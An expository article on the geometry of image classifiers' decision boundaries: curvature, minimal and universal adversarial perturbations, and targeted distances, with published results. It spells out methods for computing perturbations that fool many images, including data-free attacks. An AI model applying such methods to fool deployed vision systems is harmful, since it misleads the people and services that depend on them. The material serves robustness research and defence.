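Even with ζ = 1, a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image requires a radius of at least 15,360r. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 100r and the input sits inside it, at a distance r from the surface. A typical random direction reaches this boundary after about 12r, instead of the 55r that the flat formula gives, even though the part nearest the input looks almost flat from there. With a radius of 15,360r, the distance is about 51r.

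The condition applies to each pair of classes separately. The overall decision boundary can have a sharp corner where three classes meet, even in a linear model, but these corners do not violate the condition.

The researchers could not check the condition directly, because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead and found it nearly straight, except at corners. The curvature in one slice was low enough to meet the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the full space's dimensions, but the boundary may bend more sharply elsewhere. The table gives better, though indirect, evidence that the boundary is nearly flat, because the measured amounts of noise needed to fool the classifiers are close to the predictions.

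### Principal curvature

The ball definition describes a whole boundary by its sharpest bend. To describe how the boundary bends at one point, mathematicians use principal curvatures. A plane that contains the perpendicular at that point and one direction along the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of this curve at the point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Turning the plane around the perpendicular gives a different curve and usually a different curvature.

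The principal directions at a point on the boundary are perpendicular to one another, and the surface curves most strongly along the first, next most strongly along the second, and so on. The curvatures along these directions are the principal curvatures. A boundary in d dimensions has d − 1 of them at every point, so the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, with its 3,072 input dimensions, has 3,071.

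Let F be the rival class's score minus the score of the input's own class, so that F = 0 on the boundary. The curvature along a direction v in the surface is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² ‖∇F‖₂),

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. With this choice of F, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the input, like the sides of a bowl around something inside it. It is negative where the boundary bends away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, explain what the sign means for an attacker: along a positively curved direction, a smaller perturbation reaches the boundary than if it were flat.

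The parabola v = u² from the previous section has curvature 2 at its lowest point, (0, 0), for an input above it, so the best-fitting circle there has a radius of 0.5. DeepFool started from an input 4.25 away and stopped at this point. Paiton and colleagues point out that a positively curved boundary point can be the closest one only if its radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the input. The radius here is smaller than the distance, so DeepFool did not find the closest point.

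### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the principal curvatures of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the points closest to 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero. A few directions had clearly positive or negative curvature, and the negative ones predominated, so the boundary bent away from natural images on average. One table labels the signs the other way round, but the text and the detection method based on the signs treat the average curvature as negative.

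If the boundary bends slightly away from the input, noise must be larger to cross it. This would explain why, in the 2016 measurements, every network needed 4% to 10% more noise than the formula predicts in the smallest subspaces. But a search that works less well inside a small subspace would also produce this excess.

The few curved directions are also the most useful to an attacker. The 2017 study collected the most strongly curved directions near 100 training images and kept the 200 that these images shared most. Noise inside this 200-dimensional subspace changed the network's answers much more often than equally large noise outside it. For LeNet, a minimal perturbation had 64% of its length in the subspace, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. These shared directions also help explain universal perturbations.

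Fawzi and colleagues used the sign of the boundary's average curvature to detect perturbed images. The sign flips when an image crosses the boundary, because a surface that bends away from the image on one side bends towards it on the other. With the best threshold, the test was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. It became less accurate when they made the perturbations up to five times longer, since these images lay farther from the boundary.

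### Fifty perpendicular directions

A minimal perturbation shows where the boundary is in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues looked in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed its class, then repeatedly searched for the smallest one perpendicular to all the previous ones until they had 50.

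This search found 50 directions for every image, and the distances grew slowly. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the search would have stopped after one step, because the minimal perturbation meets a flat boundary at a right angle and every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for two of their networks can be used to calculate how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance along the first and the tenth direction.

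| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, a perturbation no longer than 0.25 could fool the classifier on 89 images, even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away in both columns, although the paper's abstract refers to how much distances "reduce" after such training.

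The boundary might still be far away between these directions. To check, the researchers drew 100 random combinations of the first two directions, the first three, and so on up to 50, and searched for the boundary along each. The distance again grew smoothly and less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, mostly over the first few. For some images, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either, but this was less common. The distance to the boundary varied less after adversarial training.

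These results contradict the early hypothesis that the inputs that fool a network are isolated points. They are compatible with the finding that random noise must be large to fool a network. The 50 dimensions make up less than 2% of the space, so the projection of a random direction onto them has only about an eighth of its full length.

All the distances are upper bounds, and because the search is greedy, a poor early choice limits every later direction. For the random combinations, the reported averages may be too low, because the researchers discarded those that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, and the boundary was probably further away in many of these directions. They discarded up to 60% of the combinations for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

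Paiton and colleagues found the slow growth in both a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, and the training method affected the distances more than the architecture did. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, but they trained each MNIST network five times and the results varied little. The search worked less well on MNIST, finding fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Many of the digits' pixels are already fully black or white, which leaves less room to change them.

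### Disputed curvature measurements

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions per image. They used a smooth activation function because the curvature formula uses second derivatives and the usual activation function has kinks. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. With ordinary training, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, as in 2017. The boundary was flatter between two test images than close to a single image, and it curved more strongly within the subspace of the ten directions than in random subspaces.

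Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to images. In random subspaces, the difference between the two kinds of training was smaller. The researchers repeated the measurements on the WideResNet with only ten images and eight directions per image, and found largely similar curvatures.

They claim that their method corrects earlier curvature formulas, including Poole and colleagues' from 2016 and one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis. They tested the formulas on a sphere of radius R in n dimensions, whose n − 1 principal curvatures all equal 1/R. With ten dimensions and a radius of 1, the average error was 0.1 for Poole's formula and about 150 for the thesis's. Their own formula was correct up to rounding.

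The error of 0.1 is less serious than it looks. On this sphere, Poole's formula produces ten numbers: nine equal to 1, which are the correct curvatures, and a 0 for the direction perpendicular to the surface. Including that 0 in the average produces an error of exactly 0.1. The thesis and the 2017 study both print Poole's formula without its division by the squared length of the gradient. If the researchers' code included this division, their curvatures were right. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for their own cases. The 2017 finding that most directions are nearly flat could therefore still be correct, even though the printed formula is wrong.

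### Why the boundary is close in some directions

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trace the shape of the boundary to the training data in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They argue that a network builds boundaries only along discriminative features, properties that help tell the classes apart. Training does not push the network to change its output along other directions, so the boundary stays far away in those directions.

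They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace chosen at random from the noise directions. In a random three-dimensional subspace of the whole space it was 27.9, because such a subspace usually contains a small part of the useful direction. The √(d/m) formula predicts about 14, but the 27.9 comes from a single subspace, and with only three dimensions the distance varies a lot from one draw to the next.

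For real images, nobody knows the useful features in advance, so the researchers sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across a picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. They measured the distance to the boundary with a version of DeepFool restricted to one band of frequencies at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

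To test whether this pattern comes from the data or the design of the networks, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, which suggests that the data causes the pattern.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a quarter of the frequency components. A network trained on these filtered images had a boundary far from the images along the missing frequencies. It still classified about 90% of the original test images correctly, about 3 percentage points fewer than a network trained on the originals. But the network trained on the originals classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it had been relying on fine detail. A few more rounds of training on filtered images pushed its boundary away along the high frequencies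 too. The boundary therefore stays close along a direction only while the training data contain a feature that keeps it there.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) offer a different explanation in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They model natural images as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A network can classify every point on this surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it. The more dimensions the surrounding space has beyond those of the surface, the more directions an attacker can use to leave the surface.

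The filtered images are hard to reconcile with this account. Removing three quarters of the frequency components leaves many more directions in which the training images do not vary, yet the boundary moved farther away along these directions instead of closer. The two explanations are compatible if Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are describing which boundaries are possible when a classifier labels its training data correctly, while the frequency experiments show which boundaries training tends to produce. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments also found that some learning algorithms are less sensitive than others to the number of extra dimensions.

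### How adversarial training moves the boundary

Adversarial training changes its training images only slightly, but it can move the boundary by much more than the size of those changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased the distance to the boundary most along high frequencies, even on CIFAR-10, where the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency.

The researchers reproduced this kind of jump with artificial data whose classes could be separated either by a simple feature, with a small gap between the classes, or by a more widely spaced pattern in which the classes alternated. When the gap was very small, the network relied on the alternating pattern and almost ignored the simple feature. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network switched abruptly to the simple feature alone. A small shift of the training points in one direction had moved the boundary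 a long way in a perpendicular direction. The researchers argue that the perturbations in adversarial training hide some features from the network in this way, so that it stops building boundaries along them.

Perturbing a few training images is enough to change the boundary locally. The researchers replaced 100 of a trained CIFAR-10 network's training images with perturbed versions that kept their true labels, then trained the network further. Afterward, the boundary was much further from these 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. It changed far less near 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

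Adversarial training can move a boundary away from the data in one norm but leave it close in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two classes that form concentric spheres. The best boundary for the L2 norm is a third sphere halfway between them. The best boundary for L∞ comes much closer to the inner sphere at some points, and its smallest L2 distance from that sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, the L2 boundary is 0.15 from both, but by their formula part of the L∞ boundary is within about 0.014 of the inner one. They use this to explain why a well-known MNIST network, trained to withstand L∞ perturbations, fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks. In their account, the network had learned the boundary that L∞ training should produce, whereas other researchers had attributed its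 failure to overfitting to the L∞ norm.

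## One perturbation that fools many inputs

A minimal perturbation is made for one input, while a universal perturbation has to fool the classifier on most inputs. The first universal perturbations published for ImageNet networks were about forty times as large as a typical minimal perturbation, but only a tenth as large as random noise with the same effect. Universal perturbations can exist only if the decision boundaries near different inputs have something in common, and researchers disagree about what that is. A backdoor trigger is also a single pattern applied to many inputs, and *Cassandra* uses universal perturbations to test for backdoors.

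### Two conditions

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, call a vector v universal if it meets two conditions:

1. Its size is within a limit: ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ.
2. It changes the predicted class, so that k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x), for at least a share 1 − δ of all inputs x.

With δ = 0.2, for example, v must fool at least 80% of inputs. The second condition counts any changed prediction, so an image that the network gets wrong without v and right with v also counts as fooled. No particular value of δ separates universal perturbations from others.

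An input has a single distance to the boundary, but the energy of a universal perturbation depends on how many inputs it has to fool. If E(s) is the size of the smallest vector that fools at least a fraction s of inputs, then E(s) never decreases as s grows.

Suppose we add the same vector (v₁, v₂) to three inputs. The first changes class once v₁ reaches 1, the second once v₂ reaches 1, and the third once v₁ + v₂ reaches 1.5. Fooling one input takes a vector with an L2 norm of at least 1, such as (1, 0). Fooling two takes at least 1.12, as with (1, 0.5), and fooling all three takes at least 1.41, as with (1, 1). Reporting a universal perturbation of size 1.12 for this classifier therefore means little without its fooling rate, which is two thirds.

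Some fooling rates are impossible no matter how large the perturbation v is. If a model has two equally common classes and one flat boundary, v moves every input the same distance in the same direction, so it can push inputs across the boundary from only one side and fools at most half of them.

### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with v = 0 and a set of sample images. It then works through the images in order:

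1. Add the current v to the image and run the network. If the class has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes the class, starting from the perturbed image x + v.
3. Add this step to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, project it back to the nearest vector that does not. In L2, this shrinks the whole vector. In L∞, it cuts every value larger than ξ down to ξ.

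After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the sample images and stops once it reaches 1 − δ. One pass is rarely enough, because a step that fools a later image can undo the effect on an earlier one.

The algorithm looks for any vector within the limit, not the smallest one, and it can miss vectors that fool more inputs. In the three-input example with a limit of 1.5, it adds (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, and their sum, (1, 1), also fools the third. With a limit of 1.2, the projection shrinks (1, 1) to about (0.85, 0.85), which fools only the third input. Further passes repeat these steps and never fool more than one input, although (1, 0.5) is within the limit and fools two. The published fooling rates are therefore lower bounds on the fraction of inputs that one perturbation of a given energy can fool.

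### Results on ImageNet

The researchers computed perturbations for six ImageNet networks from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 other images. They limited each perturbation's norm to 2,000 in L2 or 10 in L∞, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255. Both limits are about 4% of an average image's norm. A perturbation at the L2 limit changes a typical pixel value by about five levels, which is hard to see. The last column of the table gives the range of fooling rates when they tested each network's L∞ perturbation on the other five networks.

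| Network | L2 limit of 2,000 | L∞ limit of 10 | L∞ perturbation on other networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Fooling rates on new images were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the images used to compute the perturbation. The ranking of networks by how easily they are fooled depends on the norm. VGG-16 is the easiest to fool under the L2 limit and the second hardest under the L∞ limit.

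The fooling rate also depends on the attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, replaced the image-by-image steps with ordinary gradient descent on batches of 32 images, so each step is a compromise between many images. With the same L∞ limit of 10, they report fooling rates of 95.0% for VGG-19, which had looked like the most resistant network at 77.8%, and 88.9% for GoogLeNet. Some of this gain may come from how they count, because they describe their rate as the share of misclassified images, which would include images the network gets wrong without any perturbation.

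On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation fooled about 85% of images at an L2 norm of 2,000, while random vectors of the same norm fooled 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool most images. By the √d law from the previous section, a typical image is therefore about 52 from its boundary. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a vector aimed at one image's boundary would be no better than random noise for the others, and a universal perturbation would also need a norm of about 20,000.

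Finding a universal perturbation takes few images. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from 500 images fooled the network on more than 30% of new images, even though the sample could cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Newer methods work better with small samples. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that reducing the sample to 500 images lowered the original algorithm's fooling rate on AlexNet from 84.3% to 48.7%, but lowered the new method's rate only from 97.2% to 96.1%. The new method's perturbations also transferred better, fooling four other networks on 39% to 68% of images, compared with 22% to 39% for the original algorithm.

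Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded how GoogLeNet classified the perturbed images of each class and found that most of the fooled images received one of a few labels. The algorithm that computes the perturbation does not target these labels. The researchers suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the input space.

Universal perturbations are also plentiful. Each reordering of the same images produced a different vector, and the cosine between any two of five such vectors was at most 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. Because there are so many, retraining is a weak defence. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more passes on data in which half of the images carried one of ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought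 it below 76.2%.

### Flat boundaries that face the same way

The simplest explanation treats the boundary near each input as flat. Each input's minimal perturbation then points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the normals for thousands of inputs lie near one low-dimensional subspace, a vector from that subspace has a good chance of pushing many inputs across the boundary.

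In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It measures every length in units of the input's distance to the boundary and has two premises:

- There is a subspace of m dimensions that contains at least a share c of the length of almost every input's normal.
- Within a distance ρ of almost every input, moving far enough along the normal, forwards or backwards, changes the class. More exactly, if the part of v along the normal is at least as long as the minimal perturbation, then x + v or x − v has a different class from x.

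For ρ = √(em)/(δc), where e ≈ 2.718, there is then a vector v of length at most ρ such that adding or subtracting v changes the class of at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

The proof uses a random vector v of length ρ from the subspace. Its component along any one normal is typically about cρ/√m, and for each input the chance that this component is too short to fool the classifier is at most δ. Random vectors therefore fool a share of at least 1 − δ of inputs on average, so at least one vector fools at least that share. The theorem does not depend on d, the number of input values. If the normals spanned the whole space, m would equal d, so confining them to a subspace reduces the bound by a factor of √(d/m).

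For a linear model with L classes, the normals are differences between weight vectors and span at most L − 1 dimensions. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, m is at most 9 and the reduction is about 18-fold. Allowing x − v matters with two classes, because adding a single vector fools only inputs on one side of the boundary.

The 2016 study looked for such a subspace in CaffeNet by computing minimal perturbations for many images, scaling each to length 1 and putting them side by side in a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how much of the vectors' combined length lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. They fell off quickly, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the total. The singular values of random vectors fall off slowly because no direction is special. The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by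 the 100 directions with the largest singular values. It fooled nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, almost four times as many as ordinary random noise.

This evidence is limited because the researchers used DeepFool, whose perturbations can end far from perpendicular to the boundary. The matrix therefore shows only that DeepFool's directions are similar for different images, and the true normals may be more or less similar.

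To estimate roughly how much of the result a flat boundary can explain, suppose that every image lies 52 from a flat boundary whose normal lies in the 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 in that subspace then typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along each normal. It changes the class if this component points towards the boundary and is longer than 52, which happens for about 40% of images. That is close to the measured 38%, though partly by luck. The same calculation predicts that ordinary random noise fools the classifier on almost no images, but the measured rate was 10%, presumably because some images lie much closer to the boundary than others.

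The calculation also implies that random vectors of any length can fool at most half of all inputs on average, because a random vector points away from a flat boundary half the time. They can exceed this limit only if they cross the boundary of a third class. A vector chosen to suit the data can fool more than half, which the 2016 study gives as the reason its algorithm beats random draws from the subspace.

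Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later considered the flat model incomplete. In deep networks, the subspace that contains the normals usually has more dimensions than there are classes, so the theorem's limit on the size of v is too large to explain perturbations as small as those they had found.

### Boundaries that bend towards many inputs

A vector v can push an input across a curved boundary without pointing at the nearest part of it. Suppose the input sits inside a circle of radius 50, at a distance of 1 from the edge. If it moves at a right angle to the shortest route, it reaches the edge after a distance of √(2 × 50 − 1), or about 10. If the boundary were flat, this movement would run parallel to it and never reach it. The distance is the same in the opposite direction, so v and −v both work.

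The second theorem in the 2017 analysis uses this effect. It assumes that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends towards almost every input along most directions. For a random direction v in the subspace, consider the plane that contains v and the input's minimal perturbation. With probability at least 1 − β, the part of that plane where the class stays the same must lie inside a circle through the nearest boundary point, at least up to a distance ρ from the input. A number κ sets how tight the circle is. The theorem makes no assumption about the normals. Its conclusion is that some vector of length at most

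ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the class of at least a share 1 − δ − β of inputs.

The second term is roughly the sideways distance to the circle. The first allows for vectors that point slightly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows because random directions in a larger subspace are more nearly perpendicular to any given minimal perturbation. The circle has radius 1/(2κ) in the theorem's inequality and 1/κ in the paper's explanation, but this difference affects only the constants.

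With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the circle has a radius of 50 and the formula gives about 31 times the distance to the boundary. For the same m and δ, the flat theorem gives 82 times the distance, even if the subspace contains the normals completely, and it guarantees only that either v or −v works. The curved bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero, so it gives no finite value for a flat boundary.

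Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the premise on LeNet with CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the matrices of second derivatives at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images and kept the directions in which the average showed the strongest curvature towards the images. The boundary also curved along these directions towards most of 1,000 images not used in the average, provided the subspace spanned by the directions was small. Their curvature formula omits division by the gradient's length, which cannot change the sign of the curvature at any one point but gives some images more weight than others in the averages.

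They then drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise would need. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well, but it needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. The 85% result is the best evidence for the curved model, because a random vector should fool at most about half of the inputs if each has one flat boundary nearby. But the researchers report this test only for LeNet on CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for a large network on ImageNet.

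They also drew cross-sections of the boundary along perturbations from the original algorithm, which does not use curvature. On both CaffeNet and LeNet, the boundary curved strongly towards the images in these directions, while cross-sections in random directions were nearly flat. This is weaker evidence, because a vector nearly perpendicular to an image's minimal perturbation can fool the network only if the boundary curves towards it. Some of the curvature therefore follows from choosing vectors that fool the network.

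If the curved directions form a subspace, that would explain why there are so many different universal perturbations and why retraining on ten of them helps so little, because the rest of the subspace remains. The subspace may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. LeNet and another CIFAR-10 network, Network in Network, shared several of these directions almost exactly, and directions computed on CaffeNet were mostly positively curved for VGG-16 too. In a related study from the same year, Fawzi and colleagues describe the most strongly curved directions as small, localised patches of stripes, similar to the edge-detection filters in image-processing software.

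The 2026 measurements of Paiton and colleagues do not rule out the curved model, although the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to bend away from images on average, even within the subspace of directions where the boundaries were closest. Paiton and colleagues chose these directions for each image separately, while the theorem concerns directions that many images share. A boundary with 3,071 principal curvatures can also bend away from an image on average and still bend towards it along a few dozen directions. None of the studies discussed here repeated the LeNet experiment with Paiton and colleagues' corrected curvature formula.

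### Universal perturbations as features

Another possible explanation is that a universal perturbation is a strong feature of one class. If the network has learned to recognise a class by a typical pattern, such as a texture, then adding enough of that pattern to any image could make the network choose that class. This would explain the dominant labels.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect perturbations that fool many inputs to curvature. They computed the most curved directions for each class and moved test images along them. Moving along a positively curved direction raised the associated class's score for nearly all images until it was the highest. Moving along a negatively curved direction pushed images of the class out of it, and moving along flat directions had little effect. In one example, a faint pattern of diamond stripes made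 a network classify a deer, and most other pictures, as a frog.

Adding the pattern and subtracting it both raised the score, often by roughly the same amount. If the boundary were flat, subtracting the pattern would lower the score, because it would move the input away from the boundary that adding it approaches. The symmetry therefore favours the curved model. It also makes sense for a pattern, since diamond stripes are still diamond stripes when light and dark are swapped.

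Jetley and colleagues then tested whether the networks need these directions to classify ordinary images. They kept only the part of each image that lay along a limited number of directions. Relatively few of the most curved directions were enough for the networks to classify many images correctly, whereas the flattest directions were of little use. Minimal and universal perturbations also lay mostly along the directions that were useful for classification.

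The 2017 analysis suggests making networks robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. Jetley and colleagues reply that this must reduce accuracy. To illustrate, they shrink ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarge them again, which removes fine detail. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, while DeepFool perturbations computed for the unmodified network fooled it on 41.7% of images instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised this to 88.3%, though they were still only about 1.5% of the size of an image. This defence therefore loses too much accuracy for the protection it gives, but the experiment does not rule out better results from networks that use different features.

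Zhang, Benz and colleagues argue for the feature view without using the decision boundary. They fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three sets of logits. To check that this comparison is meaningful, they first added pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the photographs. In 96% of those cases, it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's logits.

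When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the image alone. The researchers conclude that the perturbation contains the features and the image acts as noise, although a person sees the reverse. The effect was weaker for a universal perturbation without a target class and disappeared for a perturbation made for one image, which behaved like noise when fed to the network by itself. This fits the idea that a perturbation made for one image works only in combination with that image.

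In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined universal perturbations aimed at ten broad ImageNet classes. When magnified, these contained recognisable bird heads, cat faces and outlines of cars. The researchers cut 64 random squares from a perturbation and tested each one separately. The squares with the most recognisable contents were also the most effective. Shifting a universal perturbation sideways weakened it, but it still worked to some extent, as a real object can still be recognised after it moves. A perturbation made for a single image did no better than chance when they moved it by more than eight pixels.

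In the same study, the researchers then measured how much information these features carry about a class. They gave every training image a random label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so only the perturbations were useful for predicting the labels. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. The best accuracy was 74.5% with perturbations made for single images and 23.2% with universal perturbations, compared with about 10% for guessing.

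The researchers also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to fool. Accuracy was still 57.4% with perturbations made for eight images, but it fell to 34.3% with sixteen and 21.8% with thirty-two. Perturbations that have to fool more images seem to contain less of what distinguishes the class in general.

Transfer between networks gives similar evidence. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that a sea lion perturbation made for AlexNet changed the classification of 47% to 60% of images on four other networks, but those networks almost never labelled the images "sea lion". That label was common only when perturbations were transferred between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% of images in one direction and 45% in the other. The pattern therefore seems to be something that one network, or one family of networks, associates with sea lions, rather than a general feature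 of sea lions, which other networks should also recognise.

The feature account and the curved model emphasise different causes but are compatible, since Jetley and colleagues find class features in the curved directions themselves. Geometry gives the conditions under which a small universal vector must exist and a way to estimate its length. The feature account provides neither, but unlike the theorems it explains why the vectors look like objects and why they send images to particular classes.

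### Attacks without the training data

If images act as noise, an attacker should be able to compute a universal perturbation with almost any images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this by replacing ImageNet with COCO, a collection of photographs made for a different task. The table compares their results with those of earlier methods, all with an L∞ limit of 10. Fast Feature Fool uses no images and computes a vector that activates every layer of the network as strongly as possible. GD-UAP is a later data-free method.

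| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues | ImageNet | 88.9% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues | COCO | 76.8% | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| GD-UAP | none | 71.4% | 63.1% | 37.3% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 56.4% | 47.1% | not reported |

The COCO figures are averages over eight perturbations, each aimed at one class, while the other methods could use whichever class was easiest. Photographs worked better as substitutes than plain white images or random noise. Images therefore do not act simply as arbitrary noise added to the perturbation, and it seems to help if the background resembles the images the perturbation will be used on later.

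Methods that need no real images have since improved. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports how well perturbations computed on one network fool five others. Perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled these networks on 67.8% of images on average, compared with 60.8% for an earlier data-free method, and those from DenseNet-121 did so on 62.7%, compared with 44.9%. An attacker can thus change most predictions without access to the victim's data or network.

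All the fooling rates in this section come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, and most of these networks date from 2012 to 2016. Many current systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limited success against transformers. These perturbations may have done poorly because they were designed for a different architecture, so the results do not show how much energy a universal perturbation made for a transformer would need. The curvature experiments also used convolutional networks, so they leave open whether a transformer's boundary bends towards its inputs along shared directions.

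## Perturbations aimed at a chosen class

A targeted perturbation has to make the classifier output one chosen class, t. This takes at least as much energy as causing just any misclassification, and usually more. The difference depends on t and on where the inputs start.

### Distance to a chosen class

The targeted distance from an input x to class t is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network output t:

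Δ_t(x) = min ‖δ‖₂ over all δ for which k̂(x + δ) = t.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) treats targeted and untargeted attacks as the same problem with different sets of acceptable classes. A targeted attack accepts only t, while an untargeted attack accepts every class except the correct one. The untargeted distance is therefore the smallest of the targeted distances:

Δ(x) = min Δ_t(x) over all classes t other than k̂(x).

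Any perturbation that changes the prediction produces some other class t, so its length is at least Δ_t(x). The shortest such perturbation leads to the nearest class, and its length is the smallest of the distances Δ_t(x).

Suppose a linear classifier takes two input values and has the scores f_A = 0, f_B = x₁ − 1 and f_C = 4x₂ − 8. At the origin the scores are 0, −1 and −8, so the classifier outputs A. B ties with A where x₁ = 1, at distance 1 from the origin, and C ties with A where x₂ = 2, at distance 2. The untargeted distance is the smaller of the two, 1.

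The earlier formula for linear models divides the gap between two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. It can underestimate the distance to a chosen class t, because t must have a higher score than every other class, not just the original one.

The input (0, 3), for example, belongs to class C, with scores of 0, −1 and 4 for A, B and C. The formula gives a distance of 5/√17, or about 1.21, to the tie between B and C. But at the nearest point on that tie, about (0.29, 1.82), B and C both score −0.71 while A scores 0, so the network outputs A. The nearest point where B ties for the highest score is (1, 2), where all three classes meet, so the targeted distance to B is √2, or about 1.41.

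### Energies between pairs of classes

The energy needed to move one class to another is the average targeted distance over all inputs of the first class. Suppose the inputs in the three-class example are (0, 0) and (−1, 0) in A, (4, 0) and (6, 0) in B, and (0, 3) and (0, 4) in C. The average L2 distances are as follows.

| Starting class | To A | To B | To C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 1.50 | 2.00 |
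| B | 4.00 | – | 2.91 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.83 | – |

Moving from A to B takes an average energy of 1.5, while moving from B to A takes 4. Both moves cross the same boundary, the line x₁ = 1. Paiton and colleagues point out that the set of inputs where two scores are equal does not depend on which class comes first. The energies differ because A's inputs lie at distances 1 and 2 from this line, while B's lie at distances 3 and 5 on the other side.

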